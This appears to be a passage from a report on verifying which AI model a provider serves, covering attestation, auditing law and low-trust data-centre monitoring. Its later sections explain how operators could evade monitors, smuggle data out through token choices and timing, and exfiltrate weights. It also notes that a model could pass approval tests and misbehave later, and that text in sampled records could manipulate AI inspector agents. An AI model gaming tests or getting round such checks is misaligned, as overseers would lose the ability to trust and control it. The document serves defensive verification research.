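The researchers say their approach cuts the time from minutes to seconds, but publish no timings. Their plan for hardware-backed attestation also depends on TDX Connect, an Intel feature for linking a confidential virtual machine directly to a GPU, which they list as a future capability. Without it, no hardware signature shows that the GPU's hash is genuine. On Nvidia's system, the encrypted channel should already detect changes to weights on their way to the GPU, so CORDE's slower check inside the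 virtual machine covers much of the same risk.

### What the protection costs

Cai and colleagues turned to protected hardware after finding that tests of outputs were unreliable. They measured its overhead by serving Llama 3 8B on one H100 with and without the protection.

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Without TEE | With TEE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% fewer |
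| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% fewer |
| Delay before first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% longer |
| Delay before first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% longer |

Commercial services usually handle many requests at once, so the second row best reflects their computing costs. A provider would need about 3% more GPUs to serve the same traffic. The overhead per request is probably lower on a busy server because one encrypted exchange between processor and GPU can serve the whole batch. Answers would begin 11 milliseconds later, a delay too short for most people to notice. Cryptographic proofs, by comparison, multiply the computing required by roughly 70 to 90.

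Confidential computing could cause a larger or smaller relative slowdown in larger models. A larger model does more computation for each exchange with the CPU, so encryption should take up a smaller share of the running time. But the largest models don't fit on one GPU, so the system must also protect traffic between GPUs. At 16-bit precision, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes, the entire memory of ten 80-gigabyte H100s. The server that Gu and colleagues tested had eight H100s, but it did not support confidential computing across more than one. Shiina and colleagues also used a single GPU, with a model of 32 billion weights.

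Newer hardware may reduce the overhead. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports that Nvidia planned to add trusted I/O to Blackwell, its next generation of chips. Trusted I/O creates a direct secure channel between a confidential virtual machine and a device, so data may no longer need to be stored in ordinary memory on the way. The 2.9% figure is good evidence that attestation adds little overhead for small models, but a regulator would need separate measurements for the largest ones.

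### Private prompts and proof of the model

Several companies have built or are developing AI services on this technology, mostly to protect users' data. Shiina and colleagues cite Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing and similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which the company described in September 2026, automatically reviews prompts and answers for safety and releases only a limited set of predefined signals. Apple distributes the reference values for its Private Cloud Compute through a public log, which makes it harder to show different values to different users.

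A provider can truthfully attest that a prompt stays private without giving any information about the weights of the model that answered it. A customer who wants privacy needs to know that the software cannot send the prompt elsewhere, and this can be true even if the software runs a 4-bit copy of the model or an untested checkpoint. Conversely, attested software could run exactly the promised model and still store every prompt for the provider to read.

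An attestation has to cover the hashes of the weights, the startup options and any fixed system prompt to provide evidence on the identity question. Someone independent of the provider also has to publish the reference values for the version that passed the tests. If classifiers send some requests to a fallback model, that model needs an attestation too. A service that calls itself confidential may meet all or none of these conditions, so a verifier has to check exactly what its measurements include.

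Privacy can also make oversight harder, because a provider that cannot read prompts has more difficulty spotting misuse or investigating a fault. In CORDE's demonstration, the provider had a second AI agent investigate the leaked secret inside the protected environment. The agent traced the leak to the web page and wrote a report that left the secret out. The user could see exactly what the provider had received. This worked in one prepared case, and the researchers do not claim that such an agent is always reliable.

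### Faults that attestation misses

A hash taken at startup identifies the weights at that moment, but they may stay in the GPU's memory for weeks, where a single flipped bit can greatly change a weight. In bfloat16, flipping the highest exponent bit changes a weight of 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10^38. Data-centre GPUs have memory that corrects most single-bit errors. If an error got past this correction, the weights would no longer match the hash, but the attestation would look the same.

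Someone could also change the weights deliberately. Spoczynski and Melara list several ways to do this, including exploiting bugs that let an attacker write to GPU memory. They suggest hashing the weights again while the model runs, and one of their examples does this every 30 seconds. Reading 100 gigabytes of weights at a terabyte per second takes a tenth of a second, so these checks would occupy the GPU's memory at least 0.3% of the time, and the hashing would add to that. Repeated checks limit how long an error can last, though they don't prevent errors.

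Attestation also gives weaker evidence of correct execution than a full cryptographic proof. It shows only that the intended software loaded, so an attestation would have matched the reference values throughout Claude's compiler fault in 2025.

### The closed parts of Nvidia's system

Outsiders can examine only part of the system that protects the GPU. Nvidia has published the source code of some drivers, but much of the firmware is secret. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors creates the attestation report, because an Nvidia presentation and the company's patents disagree. They consider this harmless, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but it shows how little a verifier can confirm independently.

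The researchers studied six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. Most commands and bulk data were encrypted, but some of the information that coordinates the two sides was not. A hostile operator could use this information to infer what the GPU was doing and, in some cases, interfere with it. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended extending the protection.

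The most important route for the identity question is CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on its GPUs, because it carries the model's weights and the code that computes with them. The software that manages this route is closed, so Gu and colleagues could not determine whether the route was fully protected. They could only describe what Nvidia would need to encrypt. Nvidia may well have encrypted all of it, but a verifier has to trust the company that it did.

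### When the operator is the party being checked

Researchers with physical access to servers have forged attestations. Intel still considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protections, according to *TEE.fail* (2025), its security notice about the latest research of this kind. Nvidia's system is meant to withstand an operator who controls the server's software and intercepts traffic between the processor and the GPU, but not one who opens the chip package and probes inside. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia considers such probing impractical, so it protects the GPU's memory with access controls and does not encrypt it while the chip runs.

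These limits are reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a cloud company. The company gains little by attacking one customer's data and would lose a lot of business if anyone found out. An employee acting alone would have to get past guards and colleagues. Attestation is also useful for checking companies that resell AI models from rented machines, because they usually have no physical access to the chips. A reseller that had to attest its weights would find it much harder to pass off a small open model as GPT-5.

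Attestation is harder to rely on when the verifier suspects the company that owns the hardware. That company controls the building, can spend months on an attack, and can buy spare chips to practise on. If the attack succeeds, the verifier receives a valid signature and the correct measurements for software that is not running. The chip's maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody discovers the theft. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds no mechanism for governing deployed AI that would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

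Attestation is strong evidence against accidental changes and against cheating through software alone. Its value against a determined owner depends on whether someone else can watch the machines.

### Signatures and the December 2026 warning

Attestation also depends on digital signatures, which protect the chip's certificate, the report and the reference values. Someone who could forge the maker's signatures using only its public keys could produce a valid report for a machine that does not exist, without access to any chip.

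On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the companies, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency, as those standards rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

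In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the companies did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that chips use for attestation. The announcement gives verifiers no reason to reject attestation reports now, but it gives them good reason to ask chip makers which signature schemes they use and when they will replace them.

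Signing keys may take longer to replace in chips than on websites. A company can usually give a web server new keys through a software update, but a key fused into a GPU stays there for the life of the chip. If the key's signature scheme became insecure, the maker would have to find another way to authenticate existing chips, or customers would have to buy new ones.

Old reports would lose value too. Suppose an auditor keeps a 2026 attestation as proof of which model a company was running. If forging its signature becomes possible in 2028, the company could claim that the report is fake or produce a different one with the same date. The auditor can guard against this by publishing a hash of each report when it arrives, provided the hash function remains secure.

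## Verification when the overseer does not trust the operator

Auditors often test a model before its release, and their findings are useful to the public only if they still apply to the system the company later serves. Attestation can establish this if the company cooperates and the auditor trusts the company's hardware. A regulator may lack both cooperation and trusted hardware, and two rival states almost certainly would.

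### How an audit stops applying

Ristea and Mavroudis describe a common arrangement in which a company gives an auditor early access to a model, and the auditor certifies that it meets some standard. The certificate should remain valid as long as the deployed system is the certified one, and the auditor has to test again if it isn't. But a model's name doesn't show whether the system has changed, so the certificate can become an unbound claim without any announcement.

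An auditor who can identify a system only by its name can either repeat the tests on a fixed schedule or treat every answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system. Ristea and Mavroudis consider both burdensome. If the auditor tests once a year and the provider makes a material change every month, the certificate describes the live service for about one month in twelve. Monthly tests would cost twelve times as much, and a change made the day after a test would still go unexamined for a month.

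### What current law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers to document how they built their models. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must also assess that risk and show through continuing audits that they comply. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the Act treats an audit as informative until the provider declares a change, so the regulator has to rely on the provider to report changes.

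Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The Commission could use them to test a live service directly, but the results would apply only to the configuration running on the day of the test.

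The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari points out that this threshold does not count computation used for inference. A provider can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers to each question, without changing the training figure.

California's SB 53 comes closer to the problem by requiring a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Ristea and Mavroudis summarise the law as requiring developers to disclose and justify such modifications, but the duty to publish a justification applies to changes in the developer's safety framework. The developer also first judges whether a modification is substantial, and outsiders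 who cannot detect a change can hardly dispute that judgement. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither New York nor California requires independent audits.

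An Illinois Act will require AI developers to undergo audits every year from 2028. According to the law firm Clark Hill, the auditor must assess whether the developer substantially complies with the Act and must examine its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. When reviewing internal controls, an auditor could ask how the company ensures that the checkpoint it tested is the one it releases. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that developers must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. These summaries could easily include a hash of the tested configuration.

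None of these provisions requires a developer to prove that the system it serves is the one it tested. Employees may be a more immediate source of evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. An engineer who knew the company was serving an untested model could use this process. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

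### How ready the technical methods are

If a legislature wanted to require such proof, it would need to know which methods companies could use. In September 2026 Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing deployed AI, seven of them for verification, on a four-point scale:

- Currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
- Near-term: the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion.
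- Requires R&D: important parts are missing and may take five to ten years.
- Speculative: the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

Ansari based the ratings on academic papers and on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and chose the more cautious rating when sources conflicted. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and differing by one step on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. Both figures are very uncertain because they are based on only seven mechanisms.

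| Verification mechanism | Rating | What providers offer |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation from a TEE | Near-term | Protected machines for rent, but no attested answers through the main model APIs |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Requires R&D | No product |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Requires R&D | No product |
| Signed reasoning and tool calls | Deployable | Signatures that let a provider's own API detect alterations |
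| Reports of capability tests | Deployable | Unsigned results |
| Records of retrieved documents | Deployable | Citations written by the model |
| Readable chain of thought | Deployable | Full or summarised reasoning |

None of the four mechanisms rated deployable would show an outsider which weights produced an answer. The three that could show this all have lower ratings. "Deployable" means that a commercial product exists, not that a regulator could rely on the product as proof.

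Some ratings may already be out of date. The one for zero-knowledge proofs may be too pessimistic, because two months after Ansari made it, Anthropic released FlashProve, which is fast enough for random audits. The one for capability reports may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had scheduled one of the services behind it, the Evals platform, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

Ansari also judged each of the 20 mechanisms against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles. Thirteen were adequate against an ordinary user with few resources. Against a state that runs the model itself, attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits gave partial protection, and the other 17 were inadequate. Most of the mechanisms depend on a commercial platform's logs and filters, which a state can avoid by running the model on its own servers.

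### Monitoring a data centre without trusting its chips

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya starts from this hardest case, with an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. The rivals might agree to run only models that have passed a shared set of tests, and to ban uses such as large-scale fraud. Cankaya assumes that the operator, which may be a government working with all its companies, wants to break the rules secretly, and that the verifier may want to steal the operator's weights.

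The design records everything first and checks a small part of it later:

1. A request enters the servers through a fibre-optic link, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap copies the traffic and hashes it in batches without interpreting it.
2. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
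3. The operator stores the original traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each group of hashes represents.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The operator has to load the matching traffic into isolated machines inside its own data centre, along with the settings needed to repeat the work.
5. The isolated machines check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the model and look for violations. Both sides then receive a short verdict.

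Because the hashes are commitments, the operator cannot rewrite a record after learning that the verifier has chosen it. An operator that cannot produce the matching traffic fails the check immediately. If the rerun gives a different result, the two sides investigate, since the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. The reruns depend on the bit-exact recomputation that Cankaya has demonstrated separately.

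Cankaya advises against trying to build a chip that both sides trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

The isolated area would instead contain at least three small clusters, built from separately sourced parts. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. A verdict leaves the area only if all three clusters agree. The shared components are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made by fusing glass fibres, which both sides can inspect under a microscope.

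Rerunning a large model quickly still requires AI chips that nobody can fully vet. A small device that the verifier trusts therefore sends each chip the inputs but not the result the operator claimed. Without that result to copy, a sabotaged chip can match it only by doing the calculation.

### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

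P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of catching the operator is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95.1%.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so checking a large data centre takes no more samples than checking a small one. But the same percentage of violations means more violations in a large data centre. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. After 300 clean checks, up to 1% of those requests, or 170 million, could still break the rules. After 11,000 clean checks, the limit falls to about 0.027%, or nearly 5 million requests. Reducing it to 1,000 requests would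 take about 51 million checks a day.

Random sampling is good at catching large-scale cheating but poor at catching a single dangerous conversation. To find rare violations, the verifier would have to screen far more records automatically or have a reason to select particular ones.

Repeated audits make detection more likely. If 0.1% of records are false and the verifier checks 300 a day, the chance of detection is 26% on the first day and 95% within ten days. Cankaya assumes that the operator wants to avoid exposure, and borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating isn't worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. At a 26% chance of detection, the loss has to be about four times the gain to deter cheating.

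If the isolated machines missed half of the false records, the overseer would need twice as many checks. Graders who overlook failures in safety tests have a similar effect.

### Accounting for spare capacity

An operator could also run secret work and leave it out of the records. The taps make this harder because the results have to leave the building, and the operator must be able to explain all outgoing traffic. Cankaya would also compare the work the operator declares with the work its chips could have done.

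Suppose a chip can produce 2,000 tokens a second under the declared settings, but the records account for only 1,400. The verifier would ask what happened to the other 30%. Low demand at night or requests that use the chip inefficiently may explain the gap, so it works better as a reason to investigate than as proof of cheating.

The verifier can check memory more directly by filling a server's memory with random data, then demanding randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. A server that has kept a hidden model in memory has no room for all the data. Fetching a missing piece from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from local memory. Filling the memory of a large group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours, so customers would notice frequent tests. According to Cankaya, nobody has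 yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a data-centre network.

### Hidden messages in ordinary traffic

The operator might also smuggle results out inside permitted traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) proposes to address this with a gateway device for the links between a data centre and the outside world.

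Some header fields in network packets hold arbitrary numbers, so an operator could use them to encode a secret. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that neither the operator nor the verifier controls. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway compares them digit by digit, writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. If the operator chose 1011 and the verifier chose 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side chose at random, the other cannot predict or steer the result. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the operator could otherwise encode a secret in the gaps between packets.

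The largest remaining leak is the model's own text, where the operator can hide messages in the token choices that rounding leaves open. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this allows about 0.1 bits per token even when the verifier knows the random seed. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

This is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate is a worst case in which every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer. Exact recomputation could bring the leak close to zero. The operator could still send information by faking hardware failures and choosing when to cut off an answer, but the researchers estimate that this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

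### Layers of verification

Two reports from July 2025 set out the broader research programme. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues, also from Oxford, proposed "digital perimeters" that commit to all the traffic of a computing cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent layers of verification, so that if one fails, the others may still expose a violation. The layers include security features inside AI chips, separate monitoring devices such as network taps, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes.

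Baker and colleagues also distinguish four things that the verifier of such an agreement would have to confirm: that the operator's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that no undeclared work happens at declared sites, and that no undeclared sites exist. The Oxford gateway helps with the first and third.

Most of the technology exists in some form, but nobody has combined it into a working system for AI.

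| Component | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices in stock exchanges and telephone networks | A version that resists attack by a hostile state |
| Gateway that cleans traffic | A research device made from a reprogrammed network switch | A hardware prototype of the Oxford design |
| Exact reruns | Software that reproduces a small model's arithmetic | Speed, and support for most leading models |
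| Isolated checking machines | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A tested version for AI |
| Memory checks | Early experiments | A demonstration across a data-centre network |

Commercial networks have used similar devices at scale. Deutsche Börse, Germany's stock exchange operator, used 60 in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. The Oxford design is much less mature. Its software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times slower than a typical link at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

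### Hidden sites, secrets and false alarms

Taps cannot monitor a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem outside their design, so an agreement would also need a way to track AI chips and look for hidden sites. Ansari adds that many small deployments may together rival one large data centre, and that an open-weight model on a private computer has no provider to monitor. A large hidden site would still need chips, electricity and staff, any of which might reveal it, and chips taken from a declared site would be missing from its inventory. These methods are therefore more promising for large operations than for small ones.

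Operators may also object that the system endangers their secrets. The isolated machines handle weights and customers' conversations, and some of those machines belong to the verifier. Cankaya accepts that leaking even a few bits from these machines could matter. The design therefore keeps the data inside the operator's building and lets the operator inspect everything that leaves. The verifier could still send one bit by deliberately causing a fault, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

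Verification also raises privacy concerns for customers. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and notes that it is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow it. Checking a small random sample on isolated machines exposes much less than continuous reading would, but the operator must store all customers' traffic for as long as the agreement requires.

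Cost may be easier to control. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. This seems achievable for the reruns because the number of checks doesn't grow with the data centre. Even with zkLLM, the much slower proof system from 2024, Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of 200,000 could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If proving time grows with the square root of model size, a model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips to produce as many. The cost of guarding every building is harder to estimate. The design depends on guards because someone with physical access to the hardware could defeat it, as with attestation.

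False alarms could be more damaging than the expense. A failed check does not show whether the operator cheated or a stray particle flipped a bit in memory. Suppose one accurate record in 100,000 fails for technical reasons. A verifier that checks 3,000 records a day would see a false alarm about once a month. Treating every failure as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but dismissing them all would let a cheating operator blame every discrepancy on faulty equipment. Cankaya recommends measuring the usual error rate before the agreement takes effect and deciding in advance how to investigate failures.

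### Whether the rules are worth verifying

A system could verify every record and still enforce rules that do little for safety. If an agreement allows only approved models, its value depends on the approval tests, and a model that recognises those tests may pass them and misbehave later. Cankaya similarly criticises agreements that would verify only totals, such as the amount of computing used in training. An overseer can learn little from those totals about whether an operator runs unapproved models or uses approved ones for banned purposes.

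Rules about use also require judgement. A machine can check whether a hash is on a list of approved models, but it may not be able to tell a fraud campaign from a novelist's research. Cankaya proposes having AI "inspector agents" read the sampled records, but acknowledges that text in those records could manipulate the agents. Verification could also give too much power to whoever writes the rules. Ansari cites earlier researchers who support controls on computing only with safeguards against this and against loss of privacy.

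Supporters can reply that better rules will also need a way to check compliance, and that governments are unlikely to accept strict limits if they cannot tell whether their rivals are following them. Ansari adds that many countries host too little computing to influence how companies train frontier models, so they have leverage mainly at deployment.

Cankaya's design also allows the rules to change without new hardware, because the taps only record traffic and do not check it against the rules. If inspectors later develop better software or discover a new kind of misuse, they can examine old records. An operator that hides banned work from today's checks could still be caught years later, if the agreement requires it to keep the records.
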